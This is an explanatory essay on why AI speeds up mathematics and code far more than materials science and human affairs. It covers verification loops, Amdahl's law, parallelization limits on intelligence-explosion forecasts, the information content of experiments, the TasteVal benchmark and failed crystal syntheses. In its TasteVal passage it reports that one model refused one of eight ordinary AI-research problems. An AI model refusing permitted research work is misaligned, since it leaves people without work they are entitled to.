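# Physical and Social Bottlenecks on AI-Driven Progress: Materials Science, Human Conflict and Other Slow Problems

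## Why code and mathematics move faster than matter and people

A bottleneck is the step that sets the speed of a whole process, so speeding up the other steps helps little. Bottlenecks matter for forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) because AI has sped up some kinds of work enormously and others hardly at all. AI systems now prove theorems and write software in hours or days where people would have needed months or years. Developing a new alloy or negotiating an end to a war still takes years. How soon AI changes the world depends a good deal on why these tasks differ and whether the difference will last.

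A recent example from mathematics concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Since the 1930s mathematicians had wanted to know whether, according to these equations, a fluid that starts out smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* noted that it was among the six still open when the AI company OpenAI published its answer on September 8, 2026. The answer is yes, for a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force.

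OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company used agents, which are copies of an AI model that can run code, look things up and send one another messages. Some groups tried to prove that the equations always behave well, and others that they can break down. Nearly 100 agents first settled a related question, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents over from other problems and passed on each group's most useful ideas. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once, and it reached its proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Writing and checking the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, took another 17 hours.

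If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have put in 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of one person's full-time work. The true figure is lower because OpenAI added agents along the way. None of that work had to wait for anything outside a computer. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The result changed little outside mathematics. Plus Magazine pointed out that engineers and weather forecasters use the equations in settings that the result does not affect.

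### The loop of proposing and checking

Much of the recent progress in code and mathematics comes from a simple loop in which a model proposes an answer, something checks it, and the model learns from the result and tries again. To fix a software fault, for example, the model writes a repair, and a program runs the software's tests and reports whether they pass. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, explains that it goes further than imitation because nobody has to show the model how to reach the answer, as long as a program can recognise a correct one.

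The same loop also works without further training. Google's AlphaEvolve uses AI models to write many candidate programs for a problem, scores them all, keeps the best and bases the next batch on them.

AI progresses faster in code and mathematics because a computer can check a proposed answer without experiments or human judgement. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, lists what makes a task suitable for such checks. People agree on what a good answer is, each check takes seconds, and many checks can run at the same time. The result should also track real quality closely and, ideally, show which of two answers is better. Wei's "law" says that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how well the task can be checked, though "proportional" is figurative because nobody has measured such a ratio. Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, quoted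 in Willison (2025), adds that it must be possible to reset the task and start afresh.

These conditions hold less well for work on matter than for software, and less well still for work on people. A small software test takes seconds, and a data centre can run thousands at once. A single furnace run can take most of a day at the A-Lab, a robot laboratory in California that makes new materials. *Combining physical models with dynamically acquired experimental information* (2026) reports a procedure in which the furnace takes about five hours to reach 1,100 °C, holds that temperature for 12 hours and then cools by itself. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes another A-Lab system, with two furnaces that hold six samples each. If each furnace runs once a day, the system processes fewer than 4,400 samples a year. A single processor running one-second tests can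 complete that many in about an hour and a quarter.

More furnaces would raise the number of samples, but a chemist who needs today's result to choose tomorrow's recipe would wait just as long. That wait limits how much the whole project can speed up, which is an example of Amdahl's law. Some materials take longer still. *Optimal Resource Utilization for Autonomous Laboratory Orchestrators* (2026) gives a time of a couple of days for one sample of a metal-organic framework, a type of porous crystal, even on a platform run by robots.

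A treaty meets almost none of the conditions. The United Nations conference on the law of the sea opened in 1973 and produced a convention in 1982, which came into force in 1994. Negotiators had one attempt and could not rerun the process from 1973 with different wording. The parties also disagreed about what a good result would be, which is why they had to negotiate.

Figures from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, partly support the idea that automatic checking explains AI's uneven progress. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated the length of task, in human working time, that AI could complete half the time. This length was doubling every two to six months in software, mathematics contests and science questions, but about every 20 months for Tesla's self-driving system. METR remarked that running and scoring a test task almost always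 costs little, which makes it easy to train AI to do better at such tasks. But driving differs from a mathematics contest in many other ways, and METR had to use a separate method to measure it. The results for ordinary websites and desktop programs fit the theory less well. A computer can score these tasks too, yet AI could only manage tasks 40 to 100 times shorter than in software and reasoning, though it improved about as quickly. Automatic checking seems to help a great deal, but it does not fully explain the differences between fields.

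A check can also be too narrow. A program may give the right output in tests and still be confusing to use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) says more generally that automatic rewards in training work only where a computer can objectively verify the output, and that even there they usually capture a small part of what people want.

In laboratory science, AI has mostly helped researchers propose hypotheses faster. *Conjecture Machines* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes how microbiologist José Penadés and his team spent most of a decade working out how certain superbugs spread resistance to antibiotics. Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist, which had no access to their unpublished result, suggested five explanations within two days, and the first matched theirs. The suggestion would have saved the team years, but they would still have needed experiments to find out which of the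 five was true.

Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 survey of 637 researchers by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. About 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research over the past two years, and 41 percent had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Respondents came from online panels, so the sample may include too many heavy users of AI. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the survey, told Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that researchers in computational fields can complete the entire loop on a computer. In physical fields, researchers have to run an experiment to check the AI's output.

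### Returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a more general way to think about this in October 2024, in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Economists ask how much more an air force can do with one extra pilot, and the answer is very little if it has run out of planes. Amodei asks the same about intelligence. The returns to intelligence are how much faster or better a task gets done when whoever does it becomes smarter. He imagines AI that surpasses Nobel Prize winners in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and runs in millions of copies. It has no body, but it can direct laboratories and people. He then lists five things that could still hold it back:

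- The speed of the outside world. Cells grow at their own pace, and an experiment on them takes as long as it takes.
- The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them. Greater intelligence might help them mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies pulling on one another by gravity, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, then halving it at the start buys one more day of useful forecast.
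- Constraints from humans. Supersonic passenger flight worked technically, and regulation and public fears kept it small.
- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light.

Amodei uses the list to reject two extreme views. He argues that superior intelligence would not transform the world within days or seconds, because hardware still has to be built and experiments still have to run. He finds it just as implausible that data and social factors already limit progress so much that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. He can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very able people would make rapid progress, particularly if they could also act in the world.

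He thinks the limits will slow progress a lot at first, but that intelligence will gradually get around most of them, though not physical laws. Biologists might learn from cells in a dish what they can now learn only from live animals, and better tools might supply the missing data. He guesses that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He doubts that it could fit 100 years into one, because some experiments must follow others and too many things would have to go right the first time.

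There is modest evidence that AI can reduce wasted experiments by choosing better candidates, even if each experiment takes as long as before. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. According to Google DeepMind, he chose two candidates and its Co-Scientist system chose three. Neither of his showed any benefit in human liver cells, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. However, five drugs are a tiny sample, and the account comes from the company that built the system.

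The economist Tyler Cowen expects slower progress than Amodei does because he thinks human imperfections and existing laws and institutions are tighter constraints, as he wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is more optimistic. According to EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Says AI Could Compress Scientific Progress*, he said in December 2026 that one year of AI-assisted research could rival 100 to 1,000 years of progress. But he also said that a drug candidate found within weeks would still face trials, manufacturing and approval. The disagreement is largely about how quickly AI will find ways around these limits. Someone who expects faster progress than Amodei can argue that AI will surpass the level he describes, and that a far more capable system might find shortcuts nobody has thought of. Amodei does expect AI to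 help build better AI, but he thinks this will affect the rest of science less than people might imagine, because the other four or five limits would then matter more.

### Four kinds of difficulty

People often call a problem "hard for AI" when they mean one of four different things: it is impossible, its outcome can't be predicted, it is slow to solve, or people's choices stand in the way.

Physical law rules out few practical goals. No amount of intelligence will make it possible to send a signal faster than light, but a cancer cure or a stronger alloy would break no known law. An argument that either will take a long time therefore needs a different basis.

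People can act effectively in a system even when they can't predict its behavior in detail. Nobody can predict where each eddy in the air around a wing will be a minute from now, but aircraft fly safely because designers leave margins and pilots correct their course. When people can measure and adjust along the way, they may not need a long forecast.

A slow task is one we know how to do but that involves waiting. The 12 hours in the furnace are an example. So is Amodei's shortage of data in particle physics, since a larger accelerator could supply the data once built. Intelligence can speed up such tasks by reducing the number of waits or replacing a slow measurement with a quicker one.

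Some obstacles exist because people chose them. A parliament, for example, could permit a new reactor tomorrow without any change in the reactor's physics. Such obstacles can vanish quickly or last for generations, and some should last because they protect people who have not agreed to a risk. Conflict adds a complication because each side can use whatever AI is available. Amodei sees no strong reason to think AI will favour peace the way he expects it to favour health.

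Real problems mix these kinds. Amodei agrees that bureaucracy slows clinical trials, but he attributes much of their length to drugs that barely work, whose small benefits show up only in very large studies. A drug with a strong effect needs fewer patients and is approved sooner. Better science could therefore reduce some of the delay by producing more effective drugs, even if the rules stayed the same.

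A problem may also look slow only because too few capable people, or none, have worked on it. The Navier–Stokes question stood open for about 90 years, even though solving it didn't require waiting for a chemical reaction or a change in the law. A problem's age is therefore poor evidence of how long it must take to solve. It is better to ask which delays would remain if thinking took no time.

Scientists adapted CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, from an immune defence in bacteria. They spent some of the time before that waiting for data, and cleverer biologists could have saved only part of the rest. CRISPR is Amodei's favourite example of needless delay. He writes that biologists had known of the defence since the 1980s and took another 25 years to see its use. But although Japanese researchers reported the defence's odd repeated stretches of DNA in 1987, biologists recognised them as part of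 an immune system only around 2005, once they had sequenced enough viruses to find matching pieces.

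## Experiments that must wait for one another

Suppose a research project takes ten years. The researchers spend six years reading, planning, calculating and writing, and four waiting for experiments to finish. If AI made all the thinking instant, the project would still take four years, so faster thinking alone could make it at most 2.5 times as fast.

Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, argued in 1967 that adding processors to a machine helps less than people hope, because some steps of a calculation have to follow others. The formula takes only a few lines to derive. Let the project's original length be 1, let f be the share of it that AI speeds up, and let S be how many times faster that share becomes. The rest still takes 1 − f, and the faster share now takes f/S, so

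speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

As S grows, f/S shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1 / (1 − f). In the example, where f is 0.6, thinking ten times as fast cuts the project from 10 years to 4.6, and thinking a hundred times as fast cuts it only to 4.06.

At that point it helps more to run fewer experiments. If thinking is instant and better judgement also halves the number of experiments, the project takes two years and goes five times as fast as the original. Cutting the experiments to a quarter makes it ten times as fast. This works only if the experiments cut are serial steps, which cannot start until an earlier one has given its result. A chemist who fires forty samples at once in forty furnaces would save money by dropping twenty of them, but no time.

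*AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025), an essay by a turbulence researcher, applies Amdahl's law to whole fields. Its rough guess is that AI could speed up about 90 percent of the work in pure mathematics and 30 percent in commercial aviation, which gives maximum speed-ups of 10 and about 1.4. The rest of the work in aviation consists of building prototypes, testing them for thousands of hours, persuading regulators and replacing fleets. The guess for mathematics already looks too low on some problems, such as the Navier–Stokes question, and the essay warns that the shares may shift once AI crosses some threshold. Forecasts based on the law go wrong when they treat today's slow share as permanent.

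The economist Benjamin Jones uses a more flexible model in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. A field's gain from AI depends on the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Bottlenecks are weaker when researchers can do more of one task to make up for doing less of another, as when a careful calculation makes an experiment unnecessary.

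### Adding more researchers

The usual way to speed up a slow project is to add people, and AI could supply the equivalent of a great many. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, OpenAI's computers could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The estimate is based on those computers generating about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and on a model using about 500,000 tokens for a research task that would take a person a working day.

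It is hard to say how much faster research would then go. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), by Phil Trammell of the research group Epoch AI, argues that the standard growth models are wrong to assume that every doubling of the number of researchers increases progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. The models do allow for diminishing returns, so twice as many researchers may produce less than twice the progress. Trammell gives the example of a factory where robots make robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

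In Trammell's model, effective research equals the lesser of two quantities. One is the raw research input, such as researchers and computing power. The other is the capacity to divide the work, run the parts at the same time and put the results back together, which he calls "parallelization technology". If a project has a thousand researchers but can use only a hundred, adding another thousand won't help, but organising them better could help a lot. An accurate simulator of the robot factory would increase this capacity, because engineers could test many changes at once without stopping the line. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, but automation could make parallelization the tighter one.

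The model matters most for AI research itself, where there is a feedback loop. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who write still better software. Against this, ideas get harder to find as a field advances. If the loop is strong enough to overcome that, progress keeps accelerating, and people call the result an intelligence explosion. Trammell distinguishes three cases once AI has fully automated research:

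- The capacity for parallel work grows at least as fast as the research input. The conclusion of the standard models then stands, and progress accelerates as they predict.
- The capacity grows faster than the technological frontier but more slowly than the research input. There is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- The capacity grows only fast enough to keep up ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate does not go on rising.

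Some numbers show how much could depend on this. Chan and colleagues use a standard equation for the quality of AI software, A:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is effective research effort, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how strongly progress responds to effort. Under full automation, E grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). They set λ to 1.40 and β to 1.01, the averages of estimates for three areas of AI research, and calculate that software progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

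We can add a ceiling of the kind Trammell describes by assuming that the capacity for parallel work rises by p percent whenever software quality rises by 1 percent, and that this capacity is the tighter limit from the start. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(pλ−β). If p is 0.85, the tenfold acceleration takes nearly three years. If p is 0.72, growth does not accelerate, and if p is lower, growth slows. Nobody has measured p, so we cannot tell from historical data on AI progress which of these futures to expect.

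The capacity to do research in parallel may be limited. Some calculations in an AI training run need the results of earlier ones, and buying more chips allows more runs without making each one shorter. A million AI researchers would also have to avoid repeating one another's work, which may be difficult if they are copies of one model with the same biases. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a fast-growing AI workforce might also do the most easily divided tasks first, leaving tasks on which extra workers help less.

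On the other hand, AI researchers can share code and experimental records without years of training, so Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many can work together. He also expects individual systems to get smarter, which would speed up research even if their number stayed the same. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add that advances in one field make research in others more productive, and that higher output pays for more research. Trammell still thinks automation will probably produce a technological explosion, but he objects to forecasts of its timing because they leave out a quantity that could matter a lot.

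Such an explosion does not seem to have started yet. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that a one-point rise on an index of AI capability makes AI research about 9 percent more productive. Self-sustaining acceleration would require at least 15 percent. They describe the 9 percent figure as a rough calculation and think it has been rising.

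Even a perfectly organised workforce has to wait for each new AI system to be trained. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more. Companies can avoid some of this wait by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, or by training more efficiently, but nobody knows how much these methods can help.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) proves that any fixed delay, however short, between finding an improvement to AI and using it in further research rules out infinite growth in a finite time. Growth in that model can still be much faster than exponential. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) expects slower growth. If every round of research improves AI by the same factor, and rounds cannot get shorter than some minimum, growth eventually becomes exponential, though faster than human researchers could sustain.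 The two results differ because Ord assumes that later rounds bring no greater proportional improvement than earlier ones.

Trammell proposes an experiment that could test some of these assumptions. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and see when extra agents mostly duplicate work. OpenAI's success with 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem suggests that very large groups can be useful in mathematics. But it doesn't show whether 1,000 agents would have done nearly as well, and the agents didn't have to wait for physical experiments, such as heating samples in a furnace.

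### How many experiments a problem needs

Even if adding more researchers cannot shorten a sequence of experiments, smarter researchers might need fewer of them. How many fewer depends on how much information each experiment provides.

Suppose exactly one of a million candidate materials has a needed property, and each is equally likely to be the one. An ideal yes-or-no test splits the remaining candidates in half, leaving 500,000 after one test, 250,000 after two, and only one after about 20. In information theory, each such test gives one bit of information, so finding the right material takes about 20 bits. But if a test can examine only one candidate at a time, a "no" removes just that candidate, and finding the right one takes about 500,000 tests on average.

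Prior knowledge is worth very different amounts in the two situations. Suppose theory or old data narrows the million candidates to a thousand before anybody runs a test:

| What each test does | Tests for 1,000,000 candidates | Tests for 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Halves the candidates | about 20 | about 10 |
| Rules out one candidate | about 500,000 on average | about 500 on average |

The same knowledge saves half the work when tests are ideal and 99.9 percent of it when they are poor. So a smarter researcher can often save the most work in the searches that look most hopeless, provided there is something to learn from before the tests begin.

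Some real problems come close to the ideal. A programmer trying to find which of a million successive versions of a program introduced a fault can test the middle one and rule out half of them. Laboratories screening for a rare infection can mix blood samples from many people and clear the whole group with one negative result. When tuning a furnace, each comparison between temperatures rules out part of the range, provided there is a single best temperature and results get steadily worse on either side of it.

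At the opposite extreme, engineers design encryption so that a wrong guess at a random key reveals nothing about the other keys. In the search for a new catalyst, one result can guide later tests, even when the search feels like guesswork. Before the First World War, Alwin Mittasch's team at the German chemical company BASF tested thousands of materials to find one that would make ammonia cheaply. An impure iron ore from Sweden worked far better than pure iron, which pointed the team towards iron with small amounts of other substances added. A good theory also connects the candidates, so that one result bears on many of them.

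*Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) models the choice of what to try first as prediction over a vast number of possible combinations. Scientists used to rely on theory and intuition for this choice, and they increasingly use AI. A ranking saves time if it puts a successful candidate near the top, even if it is wrong about some of the others.

Fewer tests do not always mean fewer rounds of waiting. In the ideal case, researchers could number the candidates in binary, which takes 20 digits, and use each test to find one digit of the right candidate's number. All 20 tests could then run on the same day. This works only if a test can examine any chosen group of candidates together, which many experiments can't do. Other experiments must be done in a fixed order. For example, researchers can't test a new compound in mice until a chemist has made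 it.

Intelligence also cannot remove the need for information. With a million equally likely candidates, no plan can reliably find the right one using ten yes-or-no tests. With a better instrument that can distinguish a thousand results, two measurements could be enough, because each can give up to about 10 bits. If noise makes a yes-or-no test give the wrong answer one time in ten, the test provides at most about half a bit, so a researcher needs nearly twice as many tests.

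*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous AI researcher, argues that intelligence cannot make up for missing information. If someone has three siblings and reveals the sex of two, no intelligence can work out the sex of the third from that statement. The essay responds to a well-known remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, that a superintelligence with a webcam would hypothesize general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. It argues that three frames do not contain enough information to single out the theory. Even when the data do determine an answer, finding it may take an impossible amount of calculation, as with the shortest route through several hundred cities.

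Yudkowsky was talking about a hypothesis, though, and proposing a theory as a possibility takes much less evidence than establishing it. Real AI systems also start with centuries of recorded observations. The essay accepts that stored knowledge lets intelligent systems avoid starting from nothing. Old papers may already contain results that make some of a new project's experiments unnecessary, and a system that has read all of them could save a lot of time. How much useful information remains in those papers is an open question, and the amount surely varies between fields.

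### A measurement of experimental judgement

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) directly measures how far better judgement reduces the need for experiments in AI research. It compared AI systems with 24 human experts on eight open-ended problems, such as choosing training data and adjusting existing models, with at least two experts per problem. Each participant, human or AI, had one data-centre chip, 40 hours of computing on it and 120 hours overall. Participants described each experiment in words, and the same separate AI model wrote and ran the code for all of them, so coding skill did not decide the outcome.

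The score depended on how much computing a researcher needed to reach a given result. If the expert took 40 hours and the AI reached the same result in 20, the AI was twice as efficient. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each problem, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. That figure covers seven of the eight problems because the model refused one. An average run cost about $280, compared with about $9,100 for a human expert.

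Experiments ran one at a time, so the gain cut serial waiting, which limits the overall speedup under Amdahl's law. If the same factor applied to the ten-year project with instant thinking, its four years of waiting would shrink to about 1.7, and the project would go almost six times as fast as it did originally.

This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final result, regardless of how long it took, has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration. AI systems have become much faster at matching an expert's result, but their ability to surpass it has grown more slowly. Their solutions also stayed close to known methods. An AI reviewer classified 540 of them and found none with a component missing from the published literature. The human experts' solutions had none either, so the lack of novelty may partly reflect what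 anyone can do in 40 hours.

Two other results bear on whether thinking can replace experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking while its experiments ran. It often wrote down numerical predictions beforehand and set conditions for stopping an experiment early. It became about 1.4 times as efficient, though the interval includes no gain. They also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, since nobody needs to run an experiment whose result they already know. The best models had closed about half the gap between the error from guessing that each score would equal the previous one and the lowest error that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will have closed 90 percent of the gap by late 2030.

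It is less clear what this means for a chemistry laboratory. Choosing between rival explanations, designing a test that distinguishes them and dropping a bad idea are useful skills anywhere. A slow laboratory might benefit more from them, because a day-long experiment leaves time to think about the next one, and extra thinking takes little time compared with a day's delay.

The problems in TasteVal were deliberately easy to check. Scoring usually took less than ten minutes and gave much the same result each time. In a variant with four of the problems, the models could not see how they were being scored, and Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert level to 0.54 times. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts in the comparison had been able to see their scores. Chemists are often in the same position as the models in this variant, because they measure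 something they hope is related to what they want.

The strongest human experts also began by repeating a run to see how much the results varied, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. An Anthropic model called Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, which could be a serious weakness in a laboratory, where samples get contaminated and instruments drift. TasteVal's researchers also didn't have to consider whether anyone could carry out an experiment by hand, since an AI coder did it for them. The factor of 2.3 is good evidence that AI can reduce the number of computational experiments needed, but for physical experiments it is only a reason to run a similar test, perhaps in one of the self-driving laboratories where software already chooses what to make next.

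### When data and simulation can replace experiments

The best hope of saving much more time is to skip most of the experiments, by predicting their results from existing data or by simulating them. The strongest example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. According to *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, working out one shape by experiment used to take a whole PhD, and AlphaFold does it in seconds. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has said that the system did a billion years of PhD work in one year, a figure based on about 200 million predicted proteins at roughly five years each. This overstates the time saved, since nobody would have measured most of those proteins, but biologists can now look up in a moment shapes that would once have taken them years to work out.

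AlphaFold could do this because other people had already done the experiments. Since 1971 researchers had been depositing measured structures in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, which held about 170,000 of them when DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2. The essay puts the work behind these data at perhaps 100,000 PhD-years. AlphaFold still needed that information, but it got far more out of it than earlier methods had. Few fields have such a large archive of the same kind of result in the same format. Proteins also offer an unusual clue to their structure, because related species carry slightly different versions of the same protein, and the differences hint at which parts touch.

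The system predicts only the shape a protein takes when it stays still. Drug developers also need to know how the protein moves, whether a molecule that binds to it reaches the right tissue, and whether patients get better. Making one step of a long process almost instant saves at most the time that step used to take, a limit known as Amdahl's law.

Simulation from known physical laws can in principle go further, since it doesn't need examples of the answer. Engineers already test far more wing shapes on computers than they could build. AI can learn to imitate such simulations using less computation, and can run enormous numbers of them at once. This can work well for short-range weather forecasts, before chaos makes them unreliable. But the essay points out that AI weather models depend on more than 50 years of work on simulators and on methods for combining them with measurements.

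The main objection is that simulators have to be checked against experiments. *The Physical World is the Hidden Compute* argues that an experiment is a kind of calculation carried out by the physical world. When a chemist mixes two liquids, every electron and every impurity affects the result, including those that a programmer would have left out. A simulation contains only what its makers put in, so if an assumption is wrong, every run repeats the mistake. Biologists came to trust AlphaFold because its predictions were tested against experiments. Every two years the organisers of a contest called CASP collect protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published, and challenge teams to predict them. In 2020 most of AlphaFold's predictions were about as accurate as the measurements.

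Checking a large set of predictions can take far fewer experiments than testing them all. If a laboratory picks 300 predictions at random from a set of a million and every one proves correct, it can be about 95 percent confident that at least 99 percent of the set is correct.

That guarantee covers typical predictions, but people searching for a new material or drug want the best of the million. Some candidates at the top of a ranking are excellent and others are overrated by the simulator, and the more candidates it ranks, the more chances a large error has to reach the top. A simulator can therefore be right about 99 percent of materials and still be wrong about most of the ten that look best. The only way to find out which of those ten are good is to make and measure them.

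## Why predicted crystals often cannot be made

Computers have proposed millions of crystals that look stable. According to *From prediction to realization*, chemists had made only several hundred of them by the time the paper was published. Many of the rest are untested. But when chemists try to make proposed crystals, they often get something else, and sometimes a material that others made decades ago.

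A crystal is a solid in which the same small arrangement of atoms repeats in every direction. To predict a new one, a researcher needs a position for each atom as well as a formula, because the same atoms can form different crystals. Carbon, for example, forms both diamond and graphite.

### From a proposed structure to a predicted crystal

The researcher first needs a structure to test. An old method is to replace one element in a known crystal with a similar element. Newer generative AI models start from randomly placed atoms and move them step by step towards an arrangement like those of the crystals in their training data.

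Atoms tend to settle into low-energy arrangements, so the next step is to calculate the energy. It depends on how all the electrons in the crystal affect one another, which is too complicated to calculate exactly for most materials. The standard approximation is density functional theory (DFT). It replaces the separate electrons with a map of how densely they fill each part of the crystal, and uses an approximate formula for the part of the energy that is hardest to calculate from that map. A program moves the atoms slightly, recalculates, and repeats until the energy stops falling. Machine-learning models trained on earlier DFT results can estimate energies much faster, so researchers often save DFT for the most promising candidates.

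A crystal with a low energy is still unstable if its atoms could reach a lower one by forming other substances. Suppose two invented elements, A and B, have only one known compound, AB. Chemists measure energy relative to the pure elements, in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom, so A and B are both at zero. AB is at −400. DFT predicts that a proposed compound, A₃B, would be at −230. Its four atoms could instead form two atoms of pure A and one unit of AB, with an average energy of −200. A₃B is 30 meV per atom lower than that, so it counts as stable. If another proposed compound, AB₃, comes out at −180, it is 20 meV per atom above a mixture of AB and B and should separate into them.

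The convex hull is the set of lowest-energy combinations at every composition. On a graph of energy against the share of B atoms, it consists of straight lines joining A to A₃B, A₃B to AB, and AB to B. Only compounds on the hull are predicted to be stable.

A compound's predicted stability can change without any change in its own energy, because the hull depends on which competing compounds are included. If somebody now finds A₂B at −340 meV per atom, the atoms of A₃B could separate into A and A₂B, with an average energy of −255 meV per atom. A₃B, at −230, is then 25 meV per atom above the hull.

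### Millions of candidates

In 2023, Google DeepMind applied this procedure with GNoME, a machine-learning system that proposed structures and estimated their energies before DFT checked them. It produced 2.2 million structures with energies below the existing hull. Many of them competed with one another, as A₂B does with A₃B, so about 380,000 remained on the hull after Google DeepMind added the new structures to it. *A Survey of AI for Materials Science* (2025) credits GNoME with more than 45,000 new prototypes, which are basic patterns of atoms that several compounds can share.

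Microsoft's MatterGen, published in 2025, is a generative model that proposes crystals directly and can target a chosen property. One of its proposals was TaCr₂O₆. A disordered form of that compound could be made, but *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that chemists had already made it in 1971.

In 2024, the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined whether GNoME's candidates were new, believable and useful. According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), they found little evidence of candidates that were all three. A separate dispute arose over a laboratory that tried to make some predicted compounds.

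### What the calculation leaves out

The energies used to calculate a hull are usually for perfect crystals at absolute zero, but chemists make crystals at hundreds or thousands of degrees. Heat favours states that atoms can form in many ways, and there are far more ways to scatter A and B atoms over a crystal at random than to put each in its assigned place. A crystal predicted to have a fixed order may therefore form with different elements sharing the same position at random, which chemists call compositional disorder.

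Suppose a randomly arranged version of A₃B has an energy of −190 meV per atom, which is 40 meV above the ordered crystal. At absolute zero, the ordered crystal is more stable. At 1,000 °C, the disorder lowers the free energy by about 62 meV per atom, which makes the disordered version more stable by 22 meV. (The 62 meV is the temperature (1,273 kelvin) times Boltzmann's constant (0.0862 meV per kelvin) times 0.56, which reflects the number of possible arrangements when a quarter of the atoms are B.) If the sample then cools quickly, the atoms don't have time to move into the ordered arrangement.

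Di Gianluca and colleagues note that about half of the entries in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, a catalogue of crystals that people have made and measured, contain some disorder. But the databases of predicted crystals use ordered structures. Ranking crystals by their energy at absolute zero can also miss familiar materials. The Materials Project, a large public database of computed crystals, lists 21 forms of silicon dioxide within 10 meV of the hull. Cristobalite, the second most common form, is not one of them, according to Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025), in *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*.

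DFT also makes errors, and an error in the energy of a competing compound can be as misleading as one in the candidate's own. The A-Lab, the robot laboratory in California, tried to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ and kept getting LaMnO₃ instead. Chemists have made LaMnO₃ many times, but DFT puts it 120 meV above the hull. With a more realistic energy for LaMnO₃, the target would no longer look stable. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) attributes three of the A-Lab's 17 failures to computational problems like this.

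Most of the other failures arose during synthesis, and 11 of them involved slow reactions. The A-Lab mixes powders and heats them, and atoms move slowly through solids. If the powders first form other compounds that are nearly as stable as the target, little energy is left to drive the last step. Two of these 11 targets did form after researchers reground the samples by hand or used a hotter furnace. One of the remaining failures produced a glass, and in another a phosphate ingredient evaporated before it could react. The last target was not quite stable even according to DFT.

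The choice of ingredients can determine whether a predicted crystal forms. For CaFe₂P₂O₉, the A-Lab's software began with four recipes, and at 1,100 °C all of them gave glassy samples with little of the target. At 800 °C the same recipes produced two phosphates, and converting these to the target would release only 8 meV per atom. The software then tried a new combination of three ingredients, each of which had appeared in a failed recipe. This mixture formed a different intermediate compound, whose conversion to the target would release 77 meV per atom, and at 1,000 °C the sample was 75 percent target, Szymanski and colleagues report. The target's calculated stability was the same for every recipe, so a chemist could not have used it to choose among them.

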